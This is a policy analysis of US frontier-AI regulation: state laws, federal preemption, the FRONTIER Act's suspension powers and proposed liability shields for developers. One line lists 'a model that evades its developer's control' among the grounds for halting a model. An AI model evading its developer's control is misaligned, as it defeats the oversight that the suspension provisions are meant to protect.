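Technology companies' first chance to escape state rules without accepting federal ones came in 2025, when a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal research group. A wish to stop free riding could not explain support for the moratorium, because it would have placed no duty on any competitor.

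The White House then tried something similar without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a conflicting state AI law. None of these measures was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

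Pressure from Washington could still influence state legislators. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026 before any court ruled. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Companies that disliked state rules could therefore hope to see some of them weakened without agreeing to a federal rule in exchange.

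Other states went ahead with frontier safety laws closely related to California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Utah's failed bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 uses, and reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year.

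This similarity weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but that count includes every AI bill and doesn't show how many concern catastrophic risk. Only three states had passed comparable frontier laws by the summer of 2026, and a developer with a safety framework written for California could probably reuse much of it in New York and Illinois.

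OpenAI described its approach to the states as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws come first and prepare the way for a national standard. This position is reasonable for a company that objects more to differences between state rules than to their strictness. ACC did much the same when it supported state laws modelled on its own Security Code and asked for a federal law.

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, announced more than $100 million in commitments when it launched in August 2025. It favours a single national standard, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes overriding state laws unless Congress adopts strong safeguards.

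In June 2026 Anthropic itself stated the same position, that state laws should stand unless Congress matched them. Its donation is some evidence that it meant this, because a company that mainly wanted to escape state laws could have kept its money or given it to the other side. Leading the Future's spending is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Brockman gives as an individual and Andreessen Horowitz has start-ups to protect.

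### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill grew out of a compromise between Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Advocacy groups in Trahan's state asked her to reconsider. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. LawAI thought the federal duties in the draft were significant but wanted Congress to override fewer state laws.

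The two sponsors narrowed the proposal and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Developer | Size, measured over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
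| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by an outside body that Commerce has licensed |

These tiers would partly close the gap that SB 53 left for a well-funded newcomer with few customers. Such a company would need a safety framework once its revenue over three years passed $50 million, and it would have to report the theft of its model weights even if it had no revenue. A developer worried about careless newcomers should therefore prefer the federal bill. But the bill lets officials raise the thresholds and not lower them, so they could not bring in smaller companies if dangerous models became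 cheaper to train.

The penalties are also heavier than SB 53's, and would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. In the earlier example of two developers, a fine had to exceed $40 million to remove the temptation to drop precautions. Fines under this bill could pass that amount in a little over 40 days.

In return for these duties, Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

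- **Transparency:** what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them.
- **Auditing:** outside assessment of a developer's handling of those risks.
- **Incident reporting:** what developers must tell governments about security failures and other dangerous events.

States could still apply general laws to developers, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to apply to laws already in force, because it also stops states from enforcing any requirement it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office strongly supports this reading, naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

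All three areas in the clause concern what a developer tells other people or lets them examine. A state requirement that developers protect their model weights, like the one proposed in California's SB 1047, does not clearly fall into any of them. The FRONTIER Act might therefore displace laws that developers had accepted, such as SB 53, and leave room for the kind of law that OpenAI opposed in 2024. Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft would also displace that kind of law, because it would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to her office. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn and that the House proposal was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

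### From a ceiling to a floor

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace the bar on state rules with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. According to the same report, her new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

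A federal floor would deny a company trying to escape state regulation most of what it wants. Suppose three states with mild rules cost a developer $2 million a year each and one strict state costs it $10 million, for a total of $16 million. A federal rule would cost $8 million. Under a ceiling, the developer pays only for the federal rule and saves $8 million. Under a floor, the mild rules disappear but the strict one remains, so if half the work for the strict state also satisfies the federal rule, the developer pays $13 million and saves $3 million. It would also pay more each time another state went further.

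Weak state rules are also the easiest to follow. Utah's bill would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, so a company that met the federal deadline of 72 hours would also have met Utah's. A 24-hour state deadline would be harder to meet, and a federal floor would leave it in place. If a state allowed more time but required reports on more kinds of incident, it would not be obvious whether its law was more protective than the federal one, and companies would not know in advance how that would be decided.

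A floor would still have some value to developers, because it would impose the same minimum on every large competitor and put licensed assessors inside the biggest of them. If the federal standard were as strict as the strictest state's, a floor and a ceiling would have the same effect until some state passed a tougher law. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, recommended roughly this approach at a panel on 1 December, where he said he wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

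Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the same panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach". In Keith's account, he neither accepted nor rejected a floor. He argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, but the FRONTIER Act's main duties would not apply to those businesses. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the original bill, which would have overridden state laws, and CCIA was not among them. CCIA may therefore object to the federal duties as well as the state ones.

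Anthropic's own draft legislation, which Politico obtained and Business Today described in October, would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the same three areas that the FRONTIER Act originally closed to the states. The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June position, because it contains federal requirements in each area. Anthropic was willing to let state laws stand while Congress did nothing, but under its draft a state could not later pass stricter rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

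ACC faced a similar choice after 2006. It opposed letting states go beyond the federal chemical rules, lost, and kept supporting the federal programme. If AI developers support Trahan's revised bill with its federal floor, that will be good evidence that they want something besides relief from state laws. Bargaining had already become difficult in the Senate, where John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). A company willing to accept any federal law would have had little reason to object to the details.

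### Who could stop a model

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, subject to conditions. The Commerce Department restricted the company's most capable models that same month, though Congress had passed no law for frontier models that set out how much danger justified such a step, how long it could last or how a company could challenge it.

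The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary judgment. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

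A developer could respond to a provisional order by asking for a hearing, at which the department would have to justify the order. Before the order became final, a court could review it only on constitutional grounds. A 45-day suspension would cost a company about $2.5 billion in revenue if it earned $20 billion a year, all of it from the suspended model. Developers therefore have a strong interest in who makes the first decision, whether or not they want dangerous models on the market.

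Anthropic's draft would give that decision to a judge. Even if Commerce found that a model posed an imminent danger, it would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for an order to suspend it. No other federal agency or official could halt a model on its own either. The scale of harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but Business Today's account lists fewer causes: cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. An imminent risk that a model would help someone make a chemical weapon might therefore not qualify.

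| | Section 550 for chemical plants | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt operations | DHS | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Reason required | The plant breaks the rules | Imminent danger to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Imminent danger on the same scale, from fewer causes |
| Who judges the company's precautions | DHS, which may not insist on a particular measure | An annual auditor, plus a licensed assessor for the largest companies, under minimum standards set by Commerce | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce |
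| Stricter state rules | Not mentioned | Barred in three areas | Overridden in the same three areas |

Anthropic and ACC both wanted to limit officials' discretion, but over different decisions. ACC accepted that DHS could close a plant for breaking the rules, but fought to stop the department from choosing the plant's chemicals or equipment. Anthropic's draft focuses on the power to stop a model. This difference makes sense because by October the government had already restricted Anthropic's products, whereas in 2005 ACC's members mostly feared what officials might demand. The draft's ban on other agencies acting alone would address a repeat of the June episode, although Anthropic may have wanted it for other reasons too.

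Requiring a judge's approval can also protect the public, because an official might use a vague safety power against a company for political reasons, and the company's customers would suffer if the official was wrong. But delay is dangerous if the official is right. A court can issue an emergency order quickly, sometimes within a day, but it would first have to evaluate a technical claim about a new model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company bears the harm from a mistake while the process continues, whereas the public bears more of it under Anthropic's draft.

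For ordinary security failures, the high threshold matters more than who makes the decision. Business Today noted that none of the year's safety lapses had caused mass casualties or damage in the billions. Neither bill would let the government suspend a model because its developer guarded the weights badly, unless the lapse showed that much worse harm was imminent. Anthropic's June framework included an option to let an agency seek to block a release when a "significant" risk of catastrophe remained. An imminent danger is harder to prove than a significant one, so the October draft would have constrained Anthropic less than its June proposal might have.

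The FRONTIER Act would give developers another protection by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to stop any action taken outside that procedure. The protection depends on the government's reason for acting, so it might not cover a restriction imposed on another ground, such as trade policy.

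The bill would also give Commerce more influence over companies' precautions than DHS ever had over those of chemical plants. Within 180 days, an under secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must cover how a company secures its unreleased model weights. For the largest developers, a licensed assessor would then judge whether the precautions were adequate, meaning that the model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill has no clause like the one in Section 550 that stopped DHS from insisting on a particular measure. If developers share ACC's main objection, they have reason to ask for such a clause.

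### Proposals to shield developers from lawsuits

Neither ACC nor the electric utilities asked Congress for general immunity from lawsuits when they sought binding rules. Proposals to shield AI developers from liability came early, and at least one leading developer backed one.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer sued for injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defence. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI, backed the idea, but the bill stalled in the state Senate that year. The bill resembled Frank Cilluffo's 2005 proposal to Congress to protect chemical companies that met an agreed standard.

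Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower federal liability shield in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have protected developers from some lawsuits over the use of their systems by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published information about how the systems worked. The bill did not require developers to meet a safety standard, and Congress did not pass it.

In 2026 OpenAI backed a much broader proposal in Illinois, SB 3444. The bill would have freed frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). The protection extended to cases in which AI helped someone create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frontier safety law that Illinois passed was a different bill, SB 315.

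Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so Anthropic was arguing against its own immediate financial interest. But the two companies were already feuding over regulation, and Anthropic had little to lose by opposing a rival's unpopular bill. Anthropic could also accept more limited protection without contradicting Fernandez's statement.

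A liability shield for the worst disasters could weaken a company's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Precautions costing $4 million a year would halve the chance and reduce the expected loss by $5 million. A developer liable for all the damage would have a financial reason to take them, but complete immunity would remove that reason.

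Lawsuits alone might not be enough, however. If the developer's assets were worth only $20 billion, it could not pay for damage beyond that amount, so its own expected loss would be $2 million and the precautions would save it just $1 million. For disasters larger than a company can pay for, a binding rule has to provide some of the incentive that fear of lawsuits provides for smaller ones. A law that removed liability without imposing enforceable precautions would leave little to replace that incentive.

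The FRONTIER Act's liability shield would protect licensed assessors but not developers. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue an assessor unless they showed, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. An assessor that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not count as having committed wilful misconduct.

Assessors have a better case for immunity than developers do. An assessor paid $5 million to examine the model in the example could not sensibly accept liability for an expected loss of $10 million, especially as it had not built the model and would not profit from its sales. Without some protection, few organisations might offer to do the work. But immunity would also make a careless assessment less costly to the assessor. The bill tries to compensate with rules against conflicts of interest and by allowing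 the government to revoke a licence. The developer could usually still be sued, because the bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, including ordinary negligence law.

The FRONTIER Act could even increase some developers' legal exposure. The largest companies would have to publish their assessors' reports, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests, but a published report describing weak precautions could help someone suing after a disaster. ACC's members had avoided detailed standards partly because of a similar fear, according to their former adviser Sal DePasquale. A developer whose main aim was to escape lawsuits would have good reason to dislike the bill.

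Businesses outside the AI industry had reasons to resist a liability shield for developers. A failure at a developer could harm them, much as an attack on a pipeline could cut off chemical makers' gas supply, and immunity would leave them to absorb the loss. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that was among the proposals awaiting the new Congress. It combined AI liability rules with mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous models.
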